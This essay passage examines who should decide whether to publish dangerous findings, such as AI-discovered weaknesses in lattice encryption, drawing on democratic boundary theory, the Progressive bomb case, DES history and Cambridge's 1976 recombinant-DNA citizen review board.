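The cryptographers who received the lattice drafts included several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, or CIRG, which advises on how to disclose a break and whom to warn. Fourteen of its 21 members list an American university. Five list universities or institutes in Switzerland, Germany, France and Singapore, and the other two list IBM Research and QEDIT, a cryptography company. None lists an affiliation in China, India, Africa or Latin America. Members serve in a personal capacity.

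Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group at the end of November, almost two weeks after several members received the company's drafts. According to *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), Weis said the group was independent of Anthropic. The group's website did not explain how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

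In the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG's members agreed with the company that the attack came nowhere near breaking NIST's standards, but they expected somebody to improve it soon. They recommended developing encryption based on more varied mathematics, even if it was somewhat less efficient, and urged AI companies to reveal which systems had resisted attack and how hard they had tried to break them.

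One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards. He knows them as well as anyone and would presumably prefer them to survive, so he presents the same problem as the flu researchers who advised on publishing flu research. That problem matters less here because Anthropic published the papers, and a cryptographer in Beijing or Nairobi can check the group's verdict. Only a few people can check what the companies and governments have said about the withheld weaknesses. An independent panel would be more useful for those, if its members could report disagreement without revealing the attack.

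### The all-subjected principle

Nearly everyone who uses a computer has an interest in these findings, so the all-affected principle would give almost everyone a say. The all-subjected principle gives it only to people bound by the authority that makes the decision. A rival who opens across the street may halve a baker's income but doesn't rule him, unlike a government that orders him to close his shop. Since democracy is a way of ruling, it makes sense to think that the people under a particular ruler have a special claim to take part.

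In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), the political philosopher Arash Abizadeh explains subjection through coercion. He argues that coercion threatens people's autonomy by subjecting them to another's will, so a state must justify it to everybody it coerces. In a democracy, he thinks, this requires letting them take part in the decision. Because border controls threaten foreigners as well as citizens with force, he concludes that foreigners have a claim to help decide them and that a state has no right to control its borders unilaterally. On his account, the threat coerces even people who don't want to cross, because it takes away an option.

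David Miller replied in 2010 that preventing someone from doing one thing is different from forcing them to do another. Someone turned away by one country may still have plenty of other places to live. If a new rule forbade a French cryptographer working from Paris for an American AI company to read a classified result, Abizadeh would presumably give her a claim to a say in that rule. On Miller's view, the government might only have closed off one of her many options. His reply seems weaker if the result is her own, because no other research project could adequately replace it.

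Other defenders of the principle rely on law instead of coercion. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Bowman 2022) introduces papers by two of them, Vuko Andrić and Ludvig Beckman. Andrić doubts that one can derive the principle from democratic ideals such as self-determination, and argues instead from the concept of democracy, which he links to self-government. If only some of the people who live under a law help make it, they govern the others, however wisely.

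Beckman concludes that if being subject to a law confers a right to take part, law must be understood as an institutionalised system of norms. On this view, a person can be subject to a law without feeling threatened by it. For example, an American official who would never reveal a secret still has a legal duty to keep it.

The difference between coercion and legal duty matters for the NSA's request. Reuters could not establish whether the agency's proposals would become formal requirements. A court wouldn't normally enforce a request, so on Beckman's view the companies may not have been subjected to the government's authority. On Abizadeh's view they might have been, if the request carried a threat. There is no public evidence of a threat, although Anthropic knew from experience that the government could force its models offline. The NSA may therefore avoid the all-subjected principle by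 making a request rather than issuing an order, even if the effect on research is the same as a ban. This is a reason to prefer a published rule, which the people bound by it can read, challenge in court and ask their representatives to repeal.

In another paper in Bowman's volume, Robert Goodin and Gustaf Arrhenius reject several ways of deciding who is subject to a law. American export controls show why this is hard. The United States claims authority over some sales between foreign companies, so a firm in Jakarta can break American law by reselling American technology to a firm in Hanoi. If claiming authority over people is enough to make them subject to a law, any parliament could give everyone on Earth a right to vote in its elections by forbidding them to break encryption. If the state must also be able to enforce its claim, a weak state would owe fewer people a say than a powerful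 state with an identical law. If only residents count, the firm in Jakarta has to obey a rule it had no part in making, which the principle was supposed to prevent.

Goodin says in Bowman's volume that people often propose this principle to limit the vote to existing citizens, then abandon it when he shows them how many foreigners it would include. The principle is narrower than its rival, but American encryption rules would still bind people well beyond the United States.

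### A published paper gives no orders

When Anthropic published its attack on HAWK, it didn't order anyone to do anything. HAWK's designers could have ignored it and kept a weak design. The lattice papers placed no duties on banks, governments or cryptographers either. Nobody was subject to Anthropic's authority in the relevant sense, so the all-subjected principle gave no outsider a claim to approve publication. The principle would give outsiders no such claim even if the company published a method for emptying every bank account in the world.

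The principle is still useful, because governments do give orders about publication. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report cryptographic weaknesses to a public agency and wait for its permission before publishing. Everyone bound by the requirement would have a claim to a say in making it. The law could then let the agency, a court or a panel of cryptographers decide on individual papers. The principle seems to settle who should make the rules for publication, but not who should approve a particular paper under them.

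That division has a practical advantage. Nobody can hold a public vote on a secret attack, but a legislature can openly debate how quickly companies must report one, which foreign agencies should be told and how long it may stay secret, without knowing which cipher is weak.

The difficulty comes when no law covers a disclosure. Nobody is then subject to a law, so the principle provides no grounds for demanding that a government pass one. A defender might answer that a legislature has in effect decided to permit whatever it leaves legal, and that citizens had their say when they elected it. That is a fair answer to an American, but not to a bank customer in Nairobi, who had no influence over what American law permits or forbids.

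### Whether imposing a risk is a kind of subjection

One could argue that the principle covers the Nairobi customer because a dangerous publication subjects her to the publisher's will. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek gives this idea some support in *Imposing Risk* (2017), though he writes about the ethics of risk, not voting. He argues that imposing a risk on somebody can restrict her autonomy even if no harm follows, because it closes off safe options. Someone whose neighbour hides traps in a field can no longer cross it safely, even if she happens to miss them all. Similarly, a published attack on a bank's encryption leaves the bank's customers without a safe way to use their accounts online. Abizadeh also objects to how coercion takes away options.

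Publishing a mathematical paper can take away a customer's options, as a threat can. But someone who makes a threat usually wants obedience, whereas a publisher may not care what the customer does next, and the paper gives her nothing to obey or disobey. Publishing it may wrong her by endangering her, as careless driving might, without ruling her.

If every imposed risk counted as subjection, this principle would also differ little from the all-affected one. It would include everyone a disclosure might harm and exclude few people other than those who could only gain. Motorists would also count as ruling pedestrians. Few people think a motorist needs each pedestrian's permission to drive, but most would agree that pedestrians should have a say in the speed limit. So even if imposed risk does count as subjection, the natural remedy is often a say in the rules for imposing it.

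The argument is stronger when the same people can impose risks year after year. It applies more to a few AI companies and a government agency that keep deciding which weaknesses to reveal, and whom to tell first, than to a student who publishes one dangerous attack. Everyone else has to plan their security around those decisions and can't realistically opt out, since a hospital in Nairobi uses much the same encryption as one in Boston. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), calls it domination when one party can interfere in another's choices without having to take account of the other's interests. Although the companies and the agency aren't issuing laws when they make these decisions, their power resembles government closely enough to give outsiders a claim to some control over it.

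They could reasonably claim a regular way to influence the arrangement, such as seats for foreign agencies on the body that sets the disclosure timetable. It's harder to see how each of them could claim a right to approve each paper. By this standard, publishing the HAWK attack wronged nobody, but a permanent arrangement between American companies and the NSA would need foreign participation.

### The *Progressive* and a secret that citizens could not examine

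Even people clearly bound by a secrecy law may have little control over it. In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland used unclassified sources and interviews to work out the basic mechanism of the hydrogen bomb for an article in the *Progressive*. The Atomic Energy Act made information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment it was created, even if a private citizen had thought of it unaided. The government went to court, and in March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred the magazine from publishing the article. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear annihilation.

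Some of the evidence was secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained security clearances to read it, but Morland and the editors refused clearances, which would have restricted what they could publish. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November.

The way the act was passed does not obviously violate the all-subjected principle, since it bound Americans, and Americans had elected the Congress that passed it. But they could not judge whether it hid the right things, because they could not see what was hidden. Voters can look at a road to judge whether the speed limit is sensible, but with a secrecy law they mostly have to trust the people who know the secret, who may also want to avoid embarrassment. American voters are in a similar position now, because they can't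 tell whether silence about the weak algorithms is protecting their bank accounts or the NSA's ability to read other people's messages.

Temporary secrecy about weaknesses in encryption is easier to justify than permanent secrecy about the bomb was. Morland's article was of little use to anyone without a weapons industry, while an attack on a cipher may need only computers. Vulnerable encryption can also be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027. Once most other organisations have done the same, the details of an attack will be much less dangerous, though adversaries could still use them to read encrypted messages they are already storing. A law could set a date for publication and require officials to justify any extension to judges or legislators who had seen the evidence. Citizens could then eventually check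 whether the secrecy had been reasonable.

### A government as a proxy

The companies could not consult the whole world, so they consulted the US government. A government speaks for people most convincingly when it shares their interests, or when they can remove it if it doesn't. The US government answers to voters in a country with about 4% of the world's population. People elsewhere can't vote it out, so they have to rely on its interests matching theirs.

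American and foreign interests overlap considerably. American hospitals and banks use the same encryption as foreign ones, and a criminal who could break it would threaten both. The NSA's advice to replace weak encryption quickly also counts in its favour, because an agency that cared only about spying would have had reason to let its targets keep using it.

But the NSA also spies on other countries, and a weakness in common encryption helps it do so. The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret for spying, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and Soghoian considers it biased. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which have always existed. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that. If it did know, the companies were consulting an agency that had chosen not to disclose the weaknesses.

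Cryptographers have older reasons for distrust. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the NSA had put a back door into a random-number generator that NIST had made a standard. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The episode helps explain why Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government, but it also shows that NIST has not always been independent enough of the NSA to do so convincingly.

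An earlier case is closer to the present one. In 1974, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard discovered a powerful method of attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened the cipher against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the method secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, described this in 1994, a few years after academics had rediscovered the attack. The secrecy helped the American government protect the people who used its standard, but designers elsewhere didn't know what to defend against. FEAL, a Japanese cipher that appeared in 1987, turned out to be very weak against the same method.

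Today's warning is useful to more people, because anyone can follow the advice to adopt post-quantum encryption. But a government or company that knows exactly which algorithm is weak, and by how much, still has an advantage, because it can replace its most exposed systems first. Britain and Cloudflare received private briefings, while an agency in Kenya or Brazil without a similar relationship would have had to read Valsorda's blog.

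The American government can therefore speak for Americans, subject to what they can find out. It can consider other people's interests, and may do so quite well, but it can't give approval on their behalf. Telling more foreign agencies would help their citizens, but it wouldn't amount to consent. Whitehouse knew about the discovery and still referred the important questions to the NSA.

### The unilateralist's curse between states

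Giving the decision to a government does reduce the risk of releasing a harmful finding by mistake. In the model from the first section, three laboratories that each decide for themselves will release a finding whose true value is −1 40% of the time. If they all defer to one government whose typical error is half as large as theirs, that chance falls to 2.3%. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deference to existing institutions partly for this reason.

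But the unilateralist's curse can return when researchers defer to different governments. Researchers in California and Beijing may each obey their own government, but if any government permits publication, everyone learns the secret. The results below assume that each government is as accurate as the one above and that their errors are independent.

| Countries where someone has the finding | At least one government wrongly permits publication |
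|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 10.9% |
| 20 | 36.9% |

Every researcher in this example has official permission, so nobody acts alone in the ordinary sense. The curse now applies to governments instead of individual researchers. A majority vote among five such governments would almost never produce the wrong decision.

There may be very few countries where someone has found these weaknesses so far, but that probably won't last. Two American companies found weaknesses separately, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Geo News quotes Soghoian: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. These arguments count heavily against a long ban on research, but less against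 a delay of a few months, which could be worthwhile if organisations used it to replace their encryption.

National controls have already failed in this field. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software but exempted printed books. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, published its source code as a set of books, and in 1997 volunteers in Norway scanned the pages and rebuilt the program without breaking any American law. The software became available abroad because the rules differed between the two countries and between printed and electronic copies of the same code.

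Sharing classified information between allies creates the opposite problem. A government that receives a secret from an ally normally can't pass it on without the ally's consent, so one cautious agency can stop all of them from warning the public. If publication would do good, and each of five equally accurate governments had a veto, they would wrongly withhold the secret 10.9% of the time. Consulting more governments therefore helps only if they agree on how to decide, for example by setting a date after which any of them may publish unless a majority objects.

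China and the United States would find such an agreement difficult because they distrust each other, and also because the model assumes a shared goal. A government that finds a weakness in encryption can also use it secretly against its rivals. Because this discloses nothing, a treaty about publication wouldn't prevent it. If both governments had the attack and preferred to keep it secret, they could comply with such a treaty and still read the messages of every country that didn't know about the weakness.

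## Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts: letting lay citizens decide

A government can pick a few citizens, show them the evidence and ask what they think, rather than speak for the public without asking. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried this in 1976, after biologists had spent several years trying to settle among themselves whether a new kind of experiment, using recombinant DNA, was safe.

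### The scientists' moratorium and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, and they called the result recombinant DNA. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the first alarm to 1971, when Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. One of Berg's students mentioned the plan at a workshop, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg asked other scientists what they thought and postponed the experiment.

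By 1973 the technique had improved so much that specialists at a meeting asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee, which in July 1974 asked scientists worldwide to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on linking DNA from animal viruses to other DNA that could copy itself. The committee couldn't enforce the request, but researchers followed it.

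About 150 scientists, some 90 of them American, met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg had the final say over the invitations. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the conference ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone and that the public had to take part. The participants never formally discussed the letter. On the last morning Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement, and only four or five people voted against it. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing its wording.

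*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most of the work should resume behind barriers matched to the estimated risk, but that a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, should wait. The day after the conference, an NIH committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for NIH-supported laboratories.

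This was close to the vote among capable agents that Bostrom and colleagues proposed four decades later, and it worked much better than anything the builders of GPT-2 managed. Most of the leading researchers knew one another, and many depended on the same funder. But the technicians who would handle the bacteria and the people who lived next to the laboratories had no vote.

### A board of residents

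Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory, the second most secure of the four types in the NIH's rules. In February 1976 it placed a notice in the classified section of a local newspaper, announcing a public meeting about renovating laboratory space for work on viruses, tumours and other material. Scheffler (2025) notes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the notice did not mention recombinant DNA. Few people came, but Harvard could have said truthfully that it had informed the public.

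Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June a Boston newspaper put the dispute on its cover. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then called public hearings. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* records him telling the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room didn't understand their abbreviations.

On 7 July the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Time's *Doomsday* reports that Harvard and MIT agreed to it. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

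Sullivan explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose residents from different parts of the city, including a structural engineer, a former mayor who ran a business, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a public health nurse and a doctor certified in infectious diseases. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic sympathetic to Science for the People, also served. Accounts give the board eight or nine members, apparently depending on whether they count the city's health commissioner, who was the board's first chairman. Sullivan rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a panel of scientists, because scientists were the ones disagreeing and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already taken a position.

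"Lay" is therefore a loose description. Nobody on the board did recombinant DNA research, but several members knew a good deal about disease. Sullivan also chose the members himself rather than drawing names by lot. This gave him the same power to shape the answer as a company that appoints its own review committee, although he had to explain his choices to an elected council and had no laboratory to protect.

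### What the board recommended

The members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In January 1977 they reported unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH's rules, with some additions. Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, describes how Vellucci proposed a complete ban, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) included these rules:

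- P3 experiments had to use specially weakened organisms that would rarely survive outside a laboratory.
- Laboratories had to train their staff, test organisms for resistance to antibiotics, try to detect whether any were living in workers' guts, and report unusual illnesses.
- Each institution's safety committee had to include somebody from the community, whom the city's health board would approve.
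- A permanent city committee would review every proposed experiment, and the city could fine an offender $200 a day or close the laboratory.
- Nobody could do experiments that required more containment than this.

Many local biologists thought the rules would cripple their research. David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city prohibited work the NIH allowed. Harvard's researchers had to borrow space at MIT or work farther away until their own laboratory was ready. Yet when the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge, partly because the argument over rules was finished there and might be about to start in neighbouring towns. Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance was at most a small reason for the industry's growth in the city, but it evidently didn't drive the industry away.

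### How well the residents judged

People on both sides admired the board's work. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* quotes praise from George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, and reports that Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. Meselson's one reservation was that requiring weakened organisms in a P3 laboratory was excessive. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who by then chaired the board, replied that the NIH might later allow some P4 experiments in P3 laboratories, and he wanted a safeguard in place before it did. The board had taken the idea of using weakened organisms from a University of Michigan study. Its members had to understand several proposals well enough to choose between them, but they didn't have to invent a containment system themselves.

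The citizens also asked about subjects that interested molecular biologists less, such as drains. When the board reconvened in 1980 to consider Biogen's plans, it learned that many nearby buildings had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which leaked into basements. Biogen said it would sterilise its waste on site. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. Biogen said the organism was harmless, but the incident showed that the drains had been worth asking about.

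Scheffler quotes the board's view that its broad membership had protected it from an "empathy factor", meaning concern that a ban would cost institutions their funding or drive researchers away. At least one virologist on the American bird flu panel later admitted to a similar concern.

The evidence that lay citizens can judge such questions well is still limited. The board mostly agreed with the NIH, so its record can't show whether informed residents decide well when they reject the experts' advice. George Church, then a young researcher at Harvard, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. That omission was forgivable for one laboratory's safety rules, but misuse would be the main issue for a panel deciding whether to publish a dangerous method.

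### Why a city could decide

An experiment takes place in a physical location, so Cambridge could inspect the laboratory, fine its owner and close it. The people most likely to catch something from it also lived nearby. In Miller's terms, the board's constituency roughly fitted its domain. The fit wasn't perfect, as Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, had unintentionally pointed out while trying to calm people: "if an organism escapes we might as well be talking about the world."

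Researchers could also take their work elsewhere. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found Biogen, did some of his gene cloning at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. Barbara Ackermann, the councillor who steered the ordinance through, said that scientists kept out of their laboratories would work in basements in Belmont, a nearby town. But people in Cambridge had less to fear from an experiment in England than from one in their own city, so their decision protected them even when others decided differently.

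Scheffler counts ninety communities around Boston that had their own recombinant DNA rules by 2024. Those rules would not have protected them from a dangerous method published elsewhere. Suppose that each community has a laboratory and a board that wrongly approves a harmful step 3.1% of the time, the same rate as the five scientists' vote in the first section. If the step is an experiment that endangers only its neighbours, about three towns will wrongly approve it and be harmed, and the other 87 will be safe. If the step is publishing a dangerous method, the chance that at least one town approves it is 1 − 0.969^90, or about 94%, and then all ninety are exposed.

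### Consultation and binding power

AI companies have a similar choice about how much power to give the public, but they often use the word "democratise" to mean something else. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of the word: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing control over decisions. The last can conflict with the others. For example, publishing a model lets more people use it, but goes against the public's wishes if the public would rather keep it restricted.

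*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) focuses on sharing control through panels. An organiser generally draws the members by lot from some population and asks them to answer a set question. The paper's Democracy Levels describe how much power a company or government hands over to such a process. Applied to a company's policy on disclosing dangerous findings, the levels would look like this.

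| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the policy alone |
| L1 | A panel makes recommendations, and the company does what it likes with them |
| L2 | The panel writes the policy, which takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The panel writes the policy, and the company can't veto it |
| L4 | A binding panel meets automatically, for example whenever a model passes a certain test |
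| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

At L1, the company consults the panel. At L2, it can still overrule the panel, but it has to do so openly. The panel's approval becomes necessary only at L3, and even there the company chooses when to ask and what to ask about. It could give the public binding power over a chatbot's tone and never ask about releases, which is why L4 matters. L3 also makes an exception for decisions that turn out to be technically or legally infeasible, so much depends on who judges feasibility.

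Formally, the Cambridge board was at L1, because the council set it up for one occasion, limited it to public health and was free to ignore it. It still had far more influence than most advisory panels, and residents who disliked how the council treated its advice could vote the councillors out. A company's customers have no such vote, so a board at the same level would give them less influence.

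In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model to follow. Roughly half of the resulting principles overlapped with the company's own list. A research model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed just as well otherwise. Ovadya and colleagues class this as arguably L1 and note that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a model it deployed. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) complains that the 79-page "constitution" Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 doesn't refer to the experiment. He praises the company for publishing its reasoning but argues that openness about a decision is different from having the authority to make it.

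The participants' inexperience was also a problem. The Odyssean Institute quotes entries such as "AI should be more convenient" as signs that nobody had told people enough about the task. A thousand people giving brief answers represent the country better than nine people meeting for a hundred hours, but the nine will understand the question better.

### The case against wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections in *Against Democratizing AI*:

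1. Wider participation doesn't meet any real demand for legitimacy.
2. It duplicates institutions that already exist.
3. It consumes a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
4. It is morally short-sighted, so the public overlooks things and creates new moral problems.
5. It is the wrong remedy, in theory and in practice, for the injustices that prompt people to ask for it.

Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

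The Cambridge case offers evidence both for and against the view that new bodies are redundant. In early 1976 Harvard had a biohazards committee, the NIH was writing its rules and the city had a permit process, but the city manager saw no need to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue. Dissenting scientists and a newspaper had to raise one. But an elected council then acted, using its ordinary public health powers, and the board reported to a city official. This is quite close to what Himmelreich recommends. His objection is weaker where no elected body covers the people at risk, as with encryption. Ovadya and colleagues argue that panels chosen by lot can work for a population of any size, including the whole world, though a company or government would still have to agree to obey them.

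The time required is a serious objection to involving everybody in everything. Few people with children and two jobs can give up a hundred hours, so the members of an unpaid board will tend to be retired or well off. Paying a small panel and using it only for a few important questions would solve much of this problem.

Himmelreich's point about legitimacy is harder to assess. Publishing a finding doesn't order anyone to do anything, so it may not need the kind of authority a law needs. Abiri would answer that some choices are still too important to leave to companies. His example is whether armed forces should use AI to pick bombing targets, which he thinks shouldn't depend on one chief executive's moral courage. Steingrüber and Baum help separate two claims such critics might be making: that rule by experts has worse results than democracy, or that it wrongs people by imposing values on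 them even when the results are good. Evidence that the public makes harmful mistakes counts against the first claim but not the second. Supporters of lay panels should be careful with the second claim, however, because a panel can also impose its values on the millions of people who were not drawn for it.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues argue in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025) that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions, though they allow that democratisation may have real drawbacks. It would be a mistake to judge binding panels by the record of consultations that companies were free to ignore.

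### When scientists and the public disagree

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The statement covers building a technology, but a government could apply the same two conditions to the release of a dangerous model or method.

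If the two groups disagree, the prohibition stays, so the rule favors caution. Suppose scientists and the public judge independently and are each wrong 3.1% of the time. Requiring both to approve lets a harmful project through 0.1% of the time and blocks a beneficial one 6.1% of the time. That is a sensible tradeoff if a harmful project could be catastrophic and a beneficial one can wait.

Scientists and the public are answering different questions, though. Scientists might agree that a system is controllable while the public still refuses it, perhaps because people expect to lose their jobs or don't trust whoever would be in control. Refusing for those reasons isn't a scientific error, and Estlund's challenge to expert rule applies to anyone who would override the refusal. The case is harder if people refuse because they disbelieve a well-supported finding, since their veto then rests on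 a mistake that only persuasion can correct.

The public might also be keen while scientists are unconvinced. People can accept risks for themselves, but here a majority would also be accepting one on behalf of the minority, and many supporters might wrongly assume that somebody had checked the risk. It makes sense to seek the scientific consensus first, so that people know what they are agreeing to. Kitcher's ideal group would also hear from specialists before choosing.

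The statement doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be, how strong the public support must be, or which country's public counts. The public of the whole world has the strongest claim to be counted, but it has no way to vote. Whoever declares that both conditions have been met would have great power, and developers would have strong reasons to lobby them.

Even if a clear majority of people approve of ever more capable models in 2026, they may be picturing something much milder than what they get. Staff at AI companies see unreleased work, which should help them forecast what is coming, but they chose to join the industry and may profit if it succeeds. A panel should therefore hear other people's forecasts as well as theirs.

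Approval would mean more if it covered specified abilities and expired when a model exceeded them. Ovadya and colleagues suggest something similar, a decision that stays binding until a model passes a particular benchmark.

### Asking the public about a secret

The Cambridge board could work in the open because biologists had already published their methods. But asking the public about a secret finding may reveal it. Suppose a company discovers how to break a common cipher with little computing power and wants to know whether people would prefer to have the details now or in a year. To answer sensibly, they need to know what the cipher protects, how long it takes to replace and how soon someone else might find the attack. An attacker could probably identify the cipher from those facts. A vaguer question would still reveal that there is something to look for, and the answers would be less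 useful.

One response is to write the rules before there is a finding. A legislature or a panel could, for example, require companies to report any practical attack on widely used encryption to certain agencies within a week and to publish it within 18 months unless a court agrees to a delay. Everyone can take part in this discussion because nobody needs to know about a real attack, so no secret can leak. Writing such rules takes months or years, but once they exist, applying them to a finding can take an afternoon.

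Rules written in advance may not fit later cases. Cambridge wrote its 1977 ordinance with university experiments in mind, which generally used less than 10 litres of bacterial culture. Biogen later wanted to grow at least ten times as much, and the city had to revise the rules. The city also discovered that it had accidentally repealed the original ordinance in 1978. When a finding is secret, someone must also decide which rule covers it, and outsiders can't check that decision at the time.

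A second response is to draw a panel by lot, swear its members to secrecy and show them the finding. They can then weigh its particular risks, which no general rule can do. The Cambridge board took about five months, but a standing panel with some training might need only days. However, any member could leak the finding alone. If each has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the risk of a leak rises quickly with the panel's size, but a smaller panel is more likely to leave out minorities altogether.

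| Panel members | Chance that somebody leaks | Chance of nobody from a group that is 10% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11% | 28% |
| 25 | 22% | 7% |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | Less than 0.01% |

Officials could lower the risk of leaks by vetting the members, but they would tend to exclude people who distrust officials, and the panel would start to resemble the cleared insiders who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers. The secrecy also weakens the panel's authority. Its members couldn't talk to their neighbours or explain a dissent, and the public would have to trust that the briefings were fair. Ovadya and colleagues want people outside a process to be able to see and understand how it reached its decision, which a confidential panel can't offer until the secrecy ends.

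The third response is to let the company or government decide now and have citizens review the decision later, when the details are safe to discuss. This causes no delay, and nobody else has to be told the details before then. The reviewers can hear evidence in public and recommend penalties or better rules. But the decision takes effect without outside approval, and the reviewers can't recall a method once it is published. They also can't examine a withheld method unless somebody has to record that it exists.

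Reviewers will also know how things turned out, which can mislead them. Fredrickson argues against judging Asilomar by whether the feared hazards appeared, because the participants couldn't have known that they never would. A fair review would start from a sealed record of the estimates and options the company had at the time.

| Response | Speed | Secrecy | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set in advance | Slow to write, quick to apply | Nothing to leak while people debate them | Everyone can take part, but not in the particular case |
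| Confidential panel | Days if it already exists, months if not | Weaker with every added member | Citizens approve the actual decision, but others can't check how |
| Review after the event | No delay | As good as the company's own | The company has to answer for its decision, but nobody outside approved it |

A legislature could combine these approaches by writing rules for routine findings, sending a few specified kinds to a panel, and requiring a later review whenever an emergency left no time to convene one. A finding would have to stay secret while the panel considered it, so delay would help anyone who wanted it withheld for good. Cambridge's council faced the same problem with its moratorium, which it set at three months and then extended by three months and again by 30 days, for a total of seven months. A time limit on secrecy that only the panel could extend would keep a company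 from suppressing a finding by dragging out the process.
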